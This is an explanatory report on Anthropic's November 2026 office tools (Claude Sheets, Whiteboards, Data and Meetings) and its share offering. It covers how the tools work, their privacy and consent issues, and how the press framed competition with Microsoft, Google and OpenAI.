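# Anthropic's November 2026 office tools: a challenge to Microsoft and Google, a step beyond coding, or a revenue move before its share sale

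## Anthropic, the office software market and the events of November 2026

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI system Claude, announced tools for everyday office work, including a shared spreadsheet, a shared whiteboard, a service that answers questions about a company's data, and an assistant that joins video calls. On the same day, Anthropic began presentations to investors for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The press explained the launch in several ways. To weigh those explanations, readers need to know who pays for Claude, what office workers already use, and how a company in the United States sells its shares.

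### Anthropic and Claude

Former leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021 (Ortutay and Condon, 2026, *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public*). Anthropic is based in San Francisco. Dario Amodei is its chief executive and his sister Daniela Amodei is its president. The company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares, defines that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

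Claude is a family of large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then produce text and computer code in reply to instructions. Anthropic offers them in several grades, from the small Haiku through Sonnet and Opus to the most capable, Fable and Mythos. Most people meet Claude as a chat app, but Anthropic also sells it in other forms. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, sets out the division that Anthropic uses in its S-1:

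- The Claude Platform lets other companies build their own software on the models, for instance a retailer's customer service bot.
- Claude Code is an agent for programmers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of several steps with tools, where a chatbot only answers a question.
- Claude Cowork is an agent for knowledge workers, people such as analysts, marketers, lawyers and managers whose job is mainly handling information. It reads files and works in other programs on the user's behalf.

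Claude can also use other companies' software through connectors, which let it read information and take actions in programs such as Salesforce, where many businesses keep their customer records.

Anthropic charges for all this by use and by subscription. It measures use in tokens, units of text about the size of a short word or part of one. The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园) examined the accounts in *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026) and found that charges by use brought in about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 and subscriptions about 20%. The subscription share covers the Pro and Max plans for individuals and the Team and Enterprise plans for organisations, which give an administrator control over employees' accounts. Individual subscribers must therefore account for less than a fifth of revenue, but Anthropic does not report their exact share.

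Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. By the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier. Many of them do not buy from Anthropic directly. About 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where those companies sell computing services and other firms' software to business customers.

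### Why programmers came first

Programmers were the first large group to use Claude heavily at work. Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview, or early trial version, in February 2025. Earlier coding assistants mostly suggested the next line, while Claude Code plans a change, writes it, tests it and fixes what fails, so an engineer can hand over a whole task. Programmers could also start using Claude without waiting for their employers. According to 极客公园's reading of the S-1, free access is in effect a way to win customers, because developers try Claude on their own, get used to it, and then press their companies to buy it. Consistent with this, Anthropic records the computing cost of free users under sales and marketing.

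Coding agents also use far more tokens than conversation does, which raises what customers spend. In the third quarter of 2026, Enterprise users who did not use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of Enterprise users with Claude Code spent about 20 times as much, or about $1,500 a month. The gap between a typical programmer and a typical office user must be smaller, since this compares the heaviest programmers with the average of everyone else, but programmers clearly still cost more.

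Ami Vora, Anthropic's chief product officer, described the same divide at the launch event, which Forlini (2026) covered for Fortune in *Anthropic launches new suits of AI office productivity tools*. She said engineers could now delegate entire tasks to AI, while work in most other teams had largely stayed the same, apart from an email written a little faster or an automatic meeting summary. Vora was promoting tools meant to close this divide, but the spending figures also suggest that it exists, and they come from a document in which Anthropic is legally responsible for what it tells investors.

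### Office suites and their AI assistants

An office suite is a bundle of programs for documents, spreadsheets, slides, mail, calendar and calls. The two largest are Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. Journalists often call Microsoft 365 "Microsoft Office", the older name for the set built around Word, Excel and PowerPoint. An employer normally buys a suite by the seat, meaning one employee's paid access. The programs share a login, file storage and administrator controls, which are much of what separates a suite from a collection of good programs by different makers.

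| Job | Microsoft 365 | Google Workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Word | Docs |
| Spreadsheets | Excel | Sheets |
| Slides | PowerPoint | Slides |
| Mail | Outlook | Gmail |
| Calendar | Outlook | Calendar |
| Video calls and chat | Teams | Meet and Chat |
| File storage | OneDrive and SharePoint | Drive |
| AI assistant | Copilot | Gemini |

Both companies had put AI into their suites (see the last row) well before November 2026. Copilot and Gemini can draft a document, summarise a chain of emails, suggest a formula or take notes in a call, all inside the programs where customers already keep their work. AI help with spreadsheets was therefore not new to customers of either suite. Anthropic was offering them a different assistant and a new place to keep their spreadsheets.

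OpenAI had also released workplace tools for ChatGPT a few weeks earlier. TechCrunch described both OpenAI and Anthropic as turning their products into "office suites of sorts", in a report reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Workplace Features To Take On Microsoft and Google* (2026).

The companies in this market are also one another's customers and investors. Microsoft and Google both hold stakes in Anthropic and sell Claude through their clouds. Microsoft also uses Claude in its own products. VentureBeat's *Anthropic gives Claude shared context across Microsoft Excel and PowerPoint* notes that Claude supplied part of the AI behind Copilot Cowork, an agent for office tasks that Microsoft introduced in March 2026. The article also describes two add-ins that let Anthropic's paying customers use Claude inside Excel and PowerPoint. So when Anthropic released its own spreadsheet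 in November, it was already earning money from people who were not planning to leave Excel.

### How a US share offering runs

Before an IPO, a company's shares belong to its founders, employees and private investors, and the public cannot buy them on a stock exchange. Going public takes several steps.

1. The company writes a registration statement, Form S-1, for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. It contains the company's accounts, a description of the business and a long list of risks. The company may submit a draft in confidence first and deal with the regulator's comments before competitors can read it.
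2. The company makes the S-1 public. The price can still be missing at this point, and Anthropic's first public version had blanks where the price range and the number of shares would later go. Under SEC procedures, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains, a company that began with a confidential draft must publish the S-1 at least 15 days before the roadshow.
3. The company announces a price range and begins the roadshow, a period of days in which its managers present the business to investors. The banks that run the sale, known as underwriters, collect orders and learn how many shares investors want and at what price.
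4. The company and the underwriters settle on one price. The range is a guide and does not bind them. When orders are strong, news of a higher price often gets out early: Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range*, reported the day before Anthropic's pricing that the company was heading for the top of its range or beyond. The SEC must also declare the registration effective before anyone can legally buy. That declaration is no verdict on whether the shares are worth the money.
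5. Trading opens on the exchange, and from then on the market sets the price. The sale itself closes shortly afterwards, when the investors' money and the new shares change hands.

The company receives money only for the shares it sells itself, not for shares that existing owners sell in the offering or that investors later trade among themselves. Good news can therefore increase the amount a company raises only if it arrives before the shares are priced. Anthropic's office tools had eight days to have that effect.

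### The dates

- **1 June 2026:** Anthropic (2026) announces that it has submitted a confidential draft S-1.
- **26 October:** The S-1 becomes public. Primack (2026), in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, observes that trading could begin before Thanksgiving, at the end of November.
- **9 November:** Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2, its most capable generally available model.
- **10 November:** Anthropic launches its spreadsheet and whiteboard in beta, meaning before they are finished, and makes its data service generally available, meaning that the beta stage is over. It also announces the meeting assistant. Separately, Anthropic (2026) opens the roadshow with a price range of $70 to $78 a share.
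- **12 November:** The meeting assistant becomes available in beta, with the publication of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Meetings, now in beta* (2026).
- **18 November:** Anthropic (2026) prices the offering at $83, above the range, and the SEC declares the registration effective.
- **19 November:** The date Anthropic gave for the start of trading on the Nasdaq exchange, under the symbol ANT.

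Customers got the meeting assistant on 12 November, though news reports from 10 November tend to treat it as part of that day's release. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans Claude Meetings to Produce Notes and Revise Work Files* (2026) pointed out on the evening of 10 November that Anthropic's own product post still described it as "coming soon".

The roadshow opened on 10 November, exactly 15 days after the S-1 became public and the earliest day the rule allowed. No such rule governed the date of the product event, for which Anthropic gathered hundreds of guests in San Francisco. But Anthropic was announcing something every few days. Anthropic's *Articles* index page lists twelve posts between 2 and 17 November, including ones on a personal finance feature and a package for manufacturers. At that rate, some releases were bound to fall during the roadshow whatever the company intended.

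### Three readings of the launch

Many headlines presented the tools as a challenge to Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Unveils Office Tools Ahead of IPO, Taking on Microsoft* (2026) added that the launch made Anthropic compete more directly with two of its own backers. Forlini put more emphasis on automation, describing Anthropic as trying to change white-collar work in general the way Claude Code had changed programming. Both articles also presented the launch as a way to increase revenue by winning more paying business customers as the share sale approached.

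These readings are compatible, and Forlini's article contains all three. A spreadsheet that Claude fills in could take work away from Excel, do part of an analyst's job and bring in subscription money at the same time. It could also do only some of these. A company might pay for Claude, save its analysts hours every week and still renew all its Microsoft licenses. Each reading therefore needs separate evidence.

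## What the new tools do and where they stop

In November, Anthropic announced Claude Whiteboards, Claude Sheets, Claude Data, Claude Meetings and a new version of Claude's interactive connectors. Its *Claude Whiteboards, Claude Sheets, and Claude Data* (2026) describes the problem the company wanted to solve: people who made a plan or a table with Claude often had to copy it into another program before colleagues could work on it, and Claude could not follow the changes made there. The new tools keep the file inside Claude, where both the team and Claude can edit it.

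Anthropic calls files of this kind artifacts, and it had been expanding them for months. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), users have been able to highlight part of a draft and have Claude change only that part since June. In September the company added Claude Docs for written documents and Claude Slides for presentations. Both are available even to free users, though they were still in beta on Enterprise plans. In October it added a tool for dashboards, which are pages of charts that track a company's figures.

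The November tools are for paying customers. The table shows who can use them and whether they are on by default. The settings for the first three come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Adds Shared Team Tools as Claude Data Leaves Beta* (2026). Those for Meetings come from Techkoll's *Anthropic låter Claude delta i Google Meet och slår ihop chatt* (2026), a Swedish article based on Anthropic's help pages.

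| Tool | Main output | Plans | Stage | Team plan | Enterprise plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whiteboards | Shared boards, timelines | All paid | Beta | On | Off until an administrator enables it |
| Sheets | Spreadsheets | All paid | Beta | On | Off until an administrator enables it |
| Data | Dashboards, data stories, narrated videos | All paid | Generally available, with some features in beta | On | On from 19 November |
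| Meetings | Notes, transcripts, files made during a call | Team and Enterprise | Beta from 12 November | On | Off until an owner enables it |

### Claude Whiteboards

A whiteboard program gives a team a shared canvas for notes, arrows and diagrams. In Claude's version, a user can describe a messy plan out loud and Claude turns it into a board with a timeline, dates and a named owner for each task. Users can also type or sketch ideas, and Claude arranges them into diagrams, flows or groups, according to Dynamic Business' *Claude Sheets, Whiteboards and Data for collaboration*. The tool works on the web, on computers and on phones.

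Anthropic gives the example of a retrospective, a meeting where a team reviews finished work. Everyone adds notes to the board, and Claude groups them by theme and drafts action items for each person. Anyone can drag a box around part of the board and ask Claude only about that part.

When the team finishes, Claude can turn the board into a document or a slide deck. The team can also save it as an image or continue in a specialist whiteboard program such as Miro or Lucid. Anthropic presents these programs as partners, though its own whiteboard does some of the same things.

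### Claude Sheets

With Sheets, a user asks for a spreadsheet in ordinary words and Claude builds it. Anthropic's examples are a hiring budget and a marketing campaign tracker. The spreadsheet can have several tabs, formulas, formatting and drop-down menus, and often takes only one request. Claude can then change individual cells, and it outlines each edit so people can see what it changed. Colleagues can work in the same sheet.

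The outlines help most with small changes to a sheet the user already knows. When Claude builds a whole budget from one sentence, every cell is new, and the user still has to check whether the formulas add up the right rows.

The main limit is in Sheets. Anthropic says it has "simple spreadsheet functionality" for now and that more is in development. Users who need all of Excel's features can export the file to Excel (.xlsx) or to CSV, a plain-text format that nearly every spreadsheet program can open. They can also use the Claude for Excel add-in or continue in a partner's tool such as Airtable or Smartsheet. An exported copy is a separate file, so later edits in Excel do not reach the version in Claude, and the team has to copy them across, which Anthropic set out to end.

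### Claude Data

Claude Data answers questions about a company's own figures. It connects to the systems that hold them, such as Salesforce or a data warehouse (a large database that gathers records from a company's other programs). Well-known warehouses include Snowflake, Amazon Redshift and Google's BigQuery. Employees can ask questions in everyday language, where previously they might have waited for an analyst to write a query, the code that fetches the data.

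The tool began as Claude Dashboards, in beta, in October. Anthropic renamed it when it became generally available, because companies were using their data for more than dashboards. The November version added three features:

- **Certified queries** let a company's data specialists approve one way of calculating a figure. Suppose the sales team counts a customer from the day a contract is signed, while finance counts from the first payment. Two dashboards could then show different totals for the same month. If the specialists certify one definition, charts that use it carry a "certified" badge.
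- **Data stories** are written accounts of what the figures show, which Claude drafts and the user then goes over. Claude can also produce short narrated videos.
- **Live sharing** is for showing dashboards to colleagues.

Certified queries and live sharing are still in beta, even though the product is labeled "generally available". The certification badge means only that a chart uses the approved definition. If Claude writes in a data story that sales fell because of a price rise, a certified sales figure does not support that explanation.

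### Interactive connectors

An ordinary connector works in the background, and the user sees only what Claude reports back in the conversation. According to Forlini, more than 9,000 apps have connectors. Their capabilities vary. Since July, for example, Claude has been able to use the Microsoft 365 connector to send email, manage calendar events and update stored files, but it can only read from Microsoft Teams. To make changes through the connector, Claude needs approval from both the administrator of the company's Microsoft accounts and the company's Claude administrator.

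Interactive connectors also show all or part of the other program on screen. Earlier versions put parts of it into the conversation, such as diagrams from the design program Figma and draft Slack messages that the user can review before posting (Anthropic, *Your favorite work tools are now interactive connectors inside Claude*). Vonk's *Claude gets Sheets, Whiteboards and Data* (2026) describes the November version, in which the whole program can open beside the conversation or fill the screen, and the user and Claude work in it together.

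The 9,000 figure counts connectors in general, so it is a poor guide to how many programs can open inside Claude. A program's maker has to embed it in Claude before it can open there. EconoTimes names Adobe, Atlassian, Box and Notion as companies whose programs do so. It also lists plugins (packages of ready-made skills for a particular program) for Salesforce, NetSuite and Workday. The Salesforce and Workday plugins were still in beta, and Salesforce has to approve each organisation that wants to use its plugin.

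### How Claude Meetings works

Like many other programs, Claude Meetings takes notes in video calls, but Claude can also start on the work people are discussing. The steps below follow Anthropic's description of the beta and *Claude Meetings Brings Live AI Help to Google Meet* (Blake, 2026), which adds details from the company's setup guide.

1. **Setting up.** A user connects Google Calendar and adds Claude to a meeting. The user can also turn on auto-join, which sends Claude to meetings automatically, and can exclude one-on-one calls.
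2. **Joining.** Claude appears in the list of participants and posts a notice in the call's chat.
3. **Following the call.** Claude transcribes what people say, describes what appears on the screen, and writes notes and a list of action items.
4. **Answering.** Anyone in the team can ask Claude a question, out loud or in the chat. By default it replies in writing, so it does not talk over people.
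5. **Looking things up.** Claude can search a person's connected tools, such as a file store or a customer database, if that person agrees.
6. **Making files.** Claude can build documents, whiteboards and slides during the call. Colleagues on the invitation can edit them while the discussion continues.
7. **Leaving.** Users can pause Claude or remove it. It can stay in a call for up to eight hours.
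8. **Afterwards.** Invited colleagues from the same organisation get an email with a link to the meeting's page in Claude. The page holds the transcript, the summary, the action items and any files. People who were part of the meeting can return later and ask Claude about it.

Each person gives the permission in step 5 separately. Claude asks the first time it needs someone's tools, and a yes also covers later requests. For now, though, Claude asks every time a request is made out loud, to confirm who is speaking. Otherwise, one person could ask a question and have Claude answer it from a colleague's files.

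The Claude Meetings beta works only with Google Meet. Sugue (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Meetings for live video calls*, still reported this limit on 16 November. Anthropic has said it will support other platforms but has not given a date. People on the individual Pro and Max plans cannot use Meetings, although they have the other three tools. Owen (2026), in *What Claude Meetings means for your team's plan*, wrote that the launch had changed nothing yet for anyone without an eligible plan or Google Meet.

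### Anthropic's example: planning a customer event

Anthropic illustrates Meetings with a team that is planning an event for customers. Claude is already on the call.

Someone asks Claude out loud to start a document for the event, and Claude drafts one from the discussion so far. The others open it and correct it while they keep talking.

The discussion moves to the budget, and someone asks what last year's event cost. Claude asks that person for approval to look it up, then posts the figure in the meeting chat and compares it with the current plan. When the team turns to the schedule, someone asks for a whiteboard, and they work on the timeline there alongside the document.

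Before the call ends, someone asks Claude to share a recap. The notes, action items, plan and whiteboard are on the meeting's page afterwards.

Without Claude, one person would probably have taken notes, another would have promised to find last year's cost, and somebody would have drawn up the schedule the next day. In the example, Claude finishes all of this by the end of the call. The team still makes the decisions and has to check Claude's work, partly while discussing something else. A wrong figure for last year's event could affect the rest of the budget discussion before anyone notices.

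Anthropic invented the example to explain the product, so it is not evidence of how well Claude does in real meetings, where people interrupt one another and change their minds. Forlini raised another possible problem, that the tools could waste tokens on material nobody uses. When one spoken sentence is enough to start a document, people can easily start one they don't much need. How often that happens will depend on how teams use the tools.

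### When Meetings became available

Anthropic described Meetings as "coming soon" on 10 November, but some reports from that day contradict this. Forlini wrote that Meetings was already in beta for Team and Enterprise plans, and EconoTimes noted that Reuters and Axios had reported the same. Levytam (2026) followed the company's wording and treated Meetings as a preview in *Anthropic Launches Claude Sheets and Whiteboards, Previews Meetings*.

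According to Anthropic's release notes, the Meetings beta began on 12 November. Blake, writing that day, also reported that it had launched "today". But Anthropic said only that Meetings was starting to roll out, so some customers may have waited longer.

The earlier reports were right about the plans and about Google Meet, which suggests that Anthropic had told reporters how the beta would work before it opened. Reuters' *Anthropic Brings Claude To Google Meet To Tackle Tasks Live* (2026) said that the feature "will let" users add Claude to calls, which fits a product about to be released. Because of the two-day gap before the public beta opened, no customer account from 10 or 11 November can describe using it.

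### Consent to transcription

Blake liked the idea of Meetings but questioned whether everyone wants an AI listening to their calls. A transcript keeps the half-formed ideas, complaints and jokes that a colleague taking notes would usually leave out, and people may speak less freely when they know others can search it later.

Claude joins calls as a visible participant and posts a notice, so it does not listen in secret. Users can pause or remove it. The system saves the transcript, a summary and descriptions of the screen, but no audio. Anthropic tells users to make sure everyone on the call is comfortable with being transcribed before they add Claude or turn on auto-join.

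That last step is advice to customers. In the process Anthropic describes, Claude joins when one person adds it or has auto-join on, and the other participants do not each have to click to agree. The notice tells them what is happening, and they can object. But an employee may find it hard to object when a manager has added Claude, and auto-join makes it easy to forget about consent.

Some American states, including California, require everyone's consent before someone records a confidential conversation, and workplace monitoring rules differ by country. In *Anthropic startet Claude Meetings, Sheets und Whiteboards*, Seyfferth (2026) advised companies in German-speaking countries to do their own checks before using the tools. A company with offices in several places may therefore need one rule about when employees can add Claude and how they should ask first.

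Saving no audio protects people's voices, but it also makes mistakes in the transcript harder to catch. If Claude mishears "fifteen" as "fifty", nobody can replay the moment unless the company has made its own recording. Without one, the transcript is the only detailed record, and colleagues who missed the meeting have little reason to doubt it.

### Outside guests

By default, Claude stays out of a call if the invitation includes someone from another organisation, and it leaves if an outsider joins partway through. This protects clients, suppliers and job applicants, who may not know the company uses Claude. It also keeps Claude out of many of the calls where notes would be most useful, such as a sales call that someone has to follow up by sending the customer a proposal.

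If an administrator changes the setting, Claude posts its notice in the chat of a call with guests but does not reply there. What the guests say still goes into the notes and the transcript. Only people in the host's organisation can open the meeting's page, so the guests cannot see or correct this record and would have to ask the host for a copy.

Anthropic is also working with makers of other meeting tools, including Gong, Granola and Otter, so that customers can send a transcript to the program they already use. A meeting guest who is happy to have notes kept in one system may want to know which others receive the transcript.

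### Company data and administrators' control

The permission rules limit whose tools Claude may search, but they do less to limit who sees the answer. When Claude posts an answer in the call's chat, everyone on the call can read it. That is harmless in the event example, since the whole team needs to know last year's cost. But if a manager asked about a colleague's salary, Claude might find the figure in a system that only the manager can open and then show it to the entire team, so the manager has to consider who is on the call before asking.

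Screen sharing raises a similar problem. Claude's description of a shared screen can stay on the meeting's page after the sharing stops, so someone who shows a confidential spreadsheet for a minute may leave a record of it without realising. Everyone in the organisation who was invited to the meeting can open that page, even if they did not attend, and it can be shared with other employees.

Some organisations cannot use the Meetings beta at all. According to Techkoll and Blake, they include:

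- organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement under which Anthropic does not keep the material they send to Claude;
- organisations with the setup for HIPAA, the American law that protects health information;
- organisations that manage their own encryption keys, the codes that unlock their stored data.

The first exclusion exists because Meetings has to store a transcript to be useful. Together, the three exclusions shut out some of the customers with the strictest data rules, such as hospitals that use Claude with patient records.

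Control over Meetings depends on the plan. On a Team plan, it is available from the start, though らぼまる's *Claude Meetings、ベータ開始 Claudeがビデオ会議に参加* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that an administrator can turn it off. On an Enterprise plan, an owner has to turn it on, and can do so for only part of the organisation. For instance, a company could let its marketing team try Meetings but not its lawyers.

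For the other tools, Enterprise administrators can also decide who gets which products and connectors, restrict what Claude may do through a connector, set spending limits and review activity logs. These controls suit large companies with staff to manage them. A small firm on a Team plan gets Whiteboards, Sheets, Data and Meetings switched on by default, and its administrator may not know about them until a colleague uses one.

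### Changes up to early December

Anthropic kept changing the product around these tools. On 24 November it announced that users could turn artifacts into Mac and Windows apps, so they can open one they use every day without going through a conversation first. On 30 November it opened a beta of Claude projects for Team and Enterprise customers. In a project, the user starts one conversation and Claude does the work in several parallel threads.

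Anthropic has also been merging its chat app with Claude Cowork, its agent for office tasks, so that users no longer choose between them. Claude works out whether a request needs a short answer or a longer piece of work. If the task involves running code or handling files, Claude works in an online workspace that Anthropic manages and returns the result for review. Techkoll reported that the merged version would become the default for Team organisations on 1 December, unless an owner chose to keep it off.

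The limits on the November tools appear to have stayed in place. Anthropic's product announcements between 13 November and 2 December included no new video service for Meetings and no end to the beta for Sheets or Whiteboards. The company could have changed smaller settings without announcing them.

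## The launch as a challenge to Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace

By November, a team could write documents, build slides and spreadsheets, sketch plans and keep meeting notes inside Claude. People use office suites for much of the same work, and many reporters compared Claude to them on the day of the launch. Some gave reasons for the comparison, while others used it mainly to tell readers what kind of product Anthropic had released.

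### How the press described the rivalry

In the passage that Slashdot reproduced, TechCrunch made the broadest claim, describing the "office suites of sorts" as a way for both Anthropic and OpenAI "to take on Microsoft and Google". On this account, several AI companies were already competing with Microsoft and Google when Anthropic launched its tools in November.

Other writers focused on Anthropic's spreadsheet tool, Sheets. In *Claude now has its own workplace tools*, Simons (2026) wrote for Android Authority that Anthropic "wants a piece of this pie", meaning Microsoft's and Google's office-suite business, and called Sheets "effectively an Excel and Google Sheets rival". Miranda (2026) wrote in *Anthropic crea su propio Office con Claude*, for the Spanish-language site Hipertextual, that Sheets competes directly with Excel. Above the article, Hipertextual rated Claude's spreadsheets better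 than Excel's, but Miranda reported no comparison of the two. He added that Microsoft had already built similar AI functions into Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The difference, in his view, was that Claude's users do not have to switch between programs.

The Indian news agency ANI developed that point furthest, in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Expands Claude AI With Spreadsheets, Data Dashboards* (2026). Microsoft and Google add AI to suites people already use, while Anthropic puts the spreadsheet, whiteboard and dashboard inside the AI product, so users can move between them without explaining the task again. This argument for preferring Claude does not depend on Sheets matching Excel function by function.

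Engadget's headline was *Anthropic takes on Google and Microsoft with Claude Sheets* (Bonifacic, 2026), and Bloomberg's headline also described Anthropic as "taking on" Microsoft. Technology journalists use that phrase for almost any product that enters a market with established competitors. In June, Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic was "taking on" both startups and large technology companies with Claude Tag, an assistant that works like a virtual employee in the chat program Slack. The phrase indicates that two products overlap, but a customer could still want both.

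Fortune was more careful in November. Forlini wrote that Anthropic's push "could put the company in closer competition" with software vendors such as Microsoft, and she did not mention Google in that sentence. Reuters described the meeting assistant as part of a push to bring AI deeper into everyday office work. Forlini's claim is easier to defend because competition gets closer as soon as some customers weigh Claude against Copilot for their AI budget. Anthropic would challenge the office suite itself only if some customers considered doing without it.

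### Where the document stays

The argument that Anthropic's tools might one day challenge Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace starts from where people keep their shared files. Anthropic uses a hiring budget as an example. Before November, a manager could ask Claude to draft the figures but would then normally move them into Excel or Google Sheets so that colleagues in finance could work on them. Once finance changed the salaries and someone in personnel added a post, Claude's draft was out of date. Only the manager needed a Claude account, while the current file was in Microsoft's or Google's software and everyone who worked on it used that software.

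Anthropic's stated aim for the new tools is that "your documents, boards, sheets, and dashboards can stay in Claude", where the team can keep editing them. If a team keeps its budget there, colleagues in finance and personnel have to open Claude to change a number. Anthropic could then gain advantages that used to go to the maker of the office suite: people's habits, the information in the file, and a stronger position when the customer decides whether to renew.

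People habitually open whichever program holds the file they need. A colleague who has never asked Claude for anything may open a shared budget to correct a salary, find the assistant beside the spreadsheet and start using it. Claude could spread through a finance department this way, much as developers spread Claude Code, but more slowly, because Sheets requires a paid plan and the employer may have to buy seats for the colleagues first.

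Default settings affect how quickly employees get used to keeping their work in Claude. According to its help page on artifacts, Anthropic turned on the templates for documents, slides and designs by default for Enterprise customers on 15 October. An administrator still has to turn on Sheets and Whiteboards, so employees at the largest customers could start keeping documents in Claude before spreadsheets.

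Claude does better work when it has the background to a request. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Sheets, Whiteboards, and Interactive Connectors* (2026) explains that programmers have an advantage because their codebase already contains what Claude needs to know. Other teams' background material is spread over emails, apps and drives. Keeping a budget in Claude can bring some of it together. If the team planned the new posts on a whiteboard, Claude can carry the plan into the spreadsheet and then into a dashboard. An assistant from another company would start without that history.

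But Claude can learn from a file without holding it. When an earlier release brought Slack and Figma into the conversation, TechRadar's *Claude just became a real productivity hub* observed that people's conversations, projects and decisions became part of the assistant's "working memory". The files stayed in the other companies' programs. Connectors therefore give Anthropic part of this advantage without a spreadsheet of its own. Microsoft and Google also have a head start in information, since their assistants work inside the programs where customers already keep years of mail and files.

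A company that uses Claude only to answer questions can replace it fairly easily, because employees can ask ChatGPT the same questions. If the company has kept a year of budgets, project boards and meeting notes in Claude, it has to move them before it cancels and then teach people where to find them. Such obstacles, which economists call switching costs, have long helped Microsoft and Google keep their customers. Until recently, Anthropic had few of them outside programming.

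Anthropic has made individual files easy to move. It offers the Excel export and, after saying that work can stay in Claude, invites users to take it into partners' tools. An exported budget keeps its figures, but the whiteboard and conversation behind them may not go with it, so a customer who leaves would lose some convenience.

The invitation also leaves room for teams to draft a budget in Claude, agree on it there, and then move it to Excel for the rest of the year. That would suit Microsoft well, because it would keep the version that accountants check and that next year's manager opens first. To detect a real move away from Excel, one could measure how many spreadsheets teams are still editing in Claude a month or two after creating them, and check whether they also keep copies elsewhere. Counting only the spreadsheets created in Claude would not distinguish between the two patterns.

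Anthropic could also compete for people's attention without storing their files. At the launch event, Nicholas Lin, who leads its products for knowledge work, promised that interactive connectors would mean "no more switching tabs". An employee could then spend most of the day in Claude while the files stayed with Atlassian or Adobe. Microsoft and Google would still store their customers' documents, but fewer people would begin their work in Word or Gmail, where the two companies offer their own assistants. Customers wouldn't have to move any files, but Anthropic would depend more on other software makers, who have to agree to let their programs run inside Claude.

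### The parallel moves by OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI was building much the same thing. *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Work to automate workplace tasks as AI race intensifies* (Revell, 2026) describes an agent, launched in July, that connects to Slack, Microsoft Teams, Google Drive and SharePoint and can run scheduled tasks in the background. Customers' files could stay in Microsoft's and Google's storage while ChatGPT worked on them.

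At its developer conference on 29 September, OpenAI gave customers a place to work together inside ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects* (Holt, 2026), published by Engadget, describes the new product and reports that ChatGPT was also coming to Slack and Microsoft Teams. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) describes ChatGPT as "a shared surface where humans and agents can collaborate" and puts its audience at 1.2 billion people a week. Many of them probably use ChatGPT outside work, so the figure is a poor measure of office customers, but it does mean that a great many employees already know the program.

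Space holds pages, files and team projects. On 16 October OpenAI began adding presentations that colleagues can edit together, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Shared Slide Editing to ChatGPT Space for Teams* (2026). OpenAI also has a counterpart to Claude Data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work for Data Teams* describes how people without specialist skills can get answers to business questions and interactive dashboards, with links to Snowflake, Tableau and Microsoft's Power BI. OpenAI scheduled a webinar on this use for 10 September, some weeks before Anthropic released its dashboards.

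Side by side, the main releases of 2026 look like this:

| Month | Company | Release |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic | Claude Tag, an assistant in Slack |
| July | OpenAI | ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks |
| September | Anthropic | Claude Docs and Claude Slides |
| September | OpenAI | Space, a shared workspace for pages and files |
| October | OpenAI | Shared slides in Space |
| October | Anthropic | Claude Dashboards |
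| November | Anthropic | Sheets, Whiteboards, Data and Meetings |

The sequence supports TechCrunch's account, since two companies with different products introduced shared documents within weeks of each other. But each company may have been mostly worried about the other. An employer that already pays for Microsoft 365 may want only one more AI subscription and choose between ChatGPT and Claude. Anthropic would then need a spreadsheet good enough that employers don't reject Claude for lacking one, but it wouldn't need to replace Excel. The modest first version of Sheets fits this explanation at least as well as it fits an attack on Microsoft, though companies often release a simple version first whatever their plans.

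Meta was taking a different approach. According to the TechCrunch passage on Slashdot, its Muse agent can build small apps as needed to help a user finish a particular task. This differs from an office suite because an app made for one person's task doesn't give colleagues a shared place to work.

Even so, small apps could matter to the makers of spreadsheets. Many people use Excel to track job applicants or project deadlines because nobody has written a program for their team. If an AI system can write that program in a minute, they may need the spreadsheet less often. Anthropic offers something similar, and its examples include an account tracker, a project status board and a table for reviewing contracts. People would still use Excel for heavy calculation but could move some of their lists to these apps. It isn't clear from the releases how many customers work this way.

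### Microsoft's shares on 10 November

Forlini reported that Microsoft's shares were down more than 2% after Anthropic announced the tools. That drop amounts to tens of billions of dollars in market value, and it may reflect how investors judged the threat to Office.

The timing casts doubt on that reading. Forlini's article appeared at 2:07 p.m. in New York, almost two hours before the stock market closed, so Microsoft's shares could have finished the day higher or lower. Reporters usually measure a fall from the previous day's closing price, and Engadget published Bonifacic's story at 12:30 p.m., three hours after trading began. If investors learned of the tools at about that time, part of the fall may have happened before the news.

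Investors were also nervous about AI companies in general. On 5 November the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 4.4%, and stocks tied to AI data centres led the decline, according to The Daily News' *Brutal AI stock sell-off sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns* (Compton, 2026) linked the losses to the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections, which raised doubts about the future of data centre development. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, lost about 5% that day.

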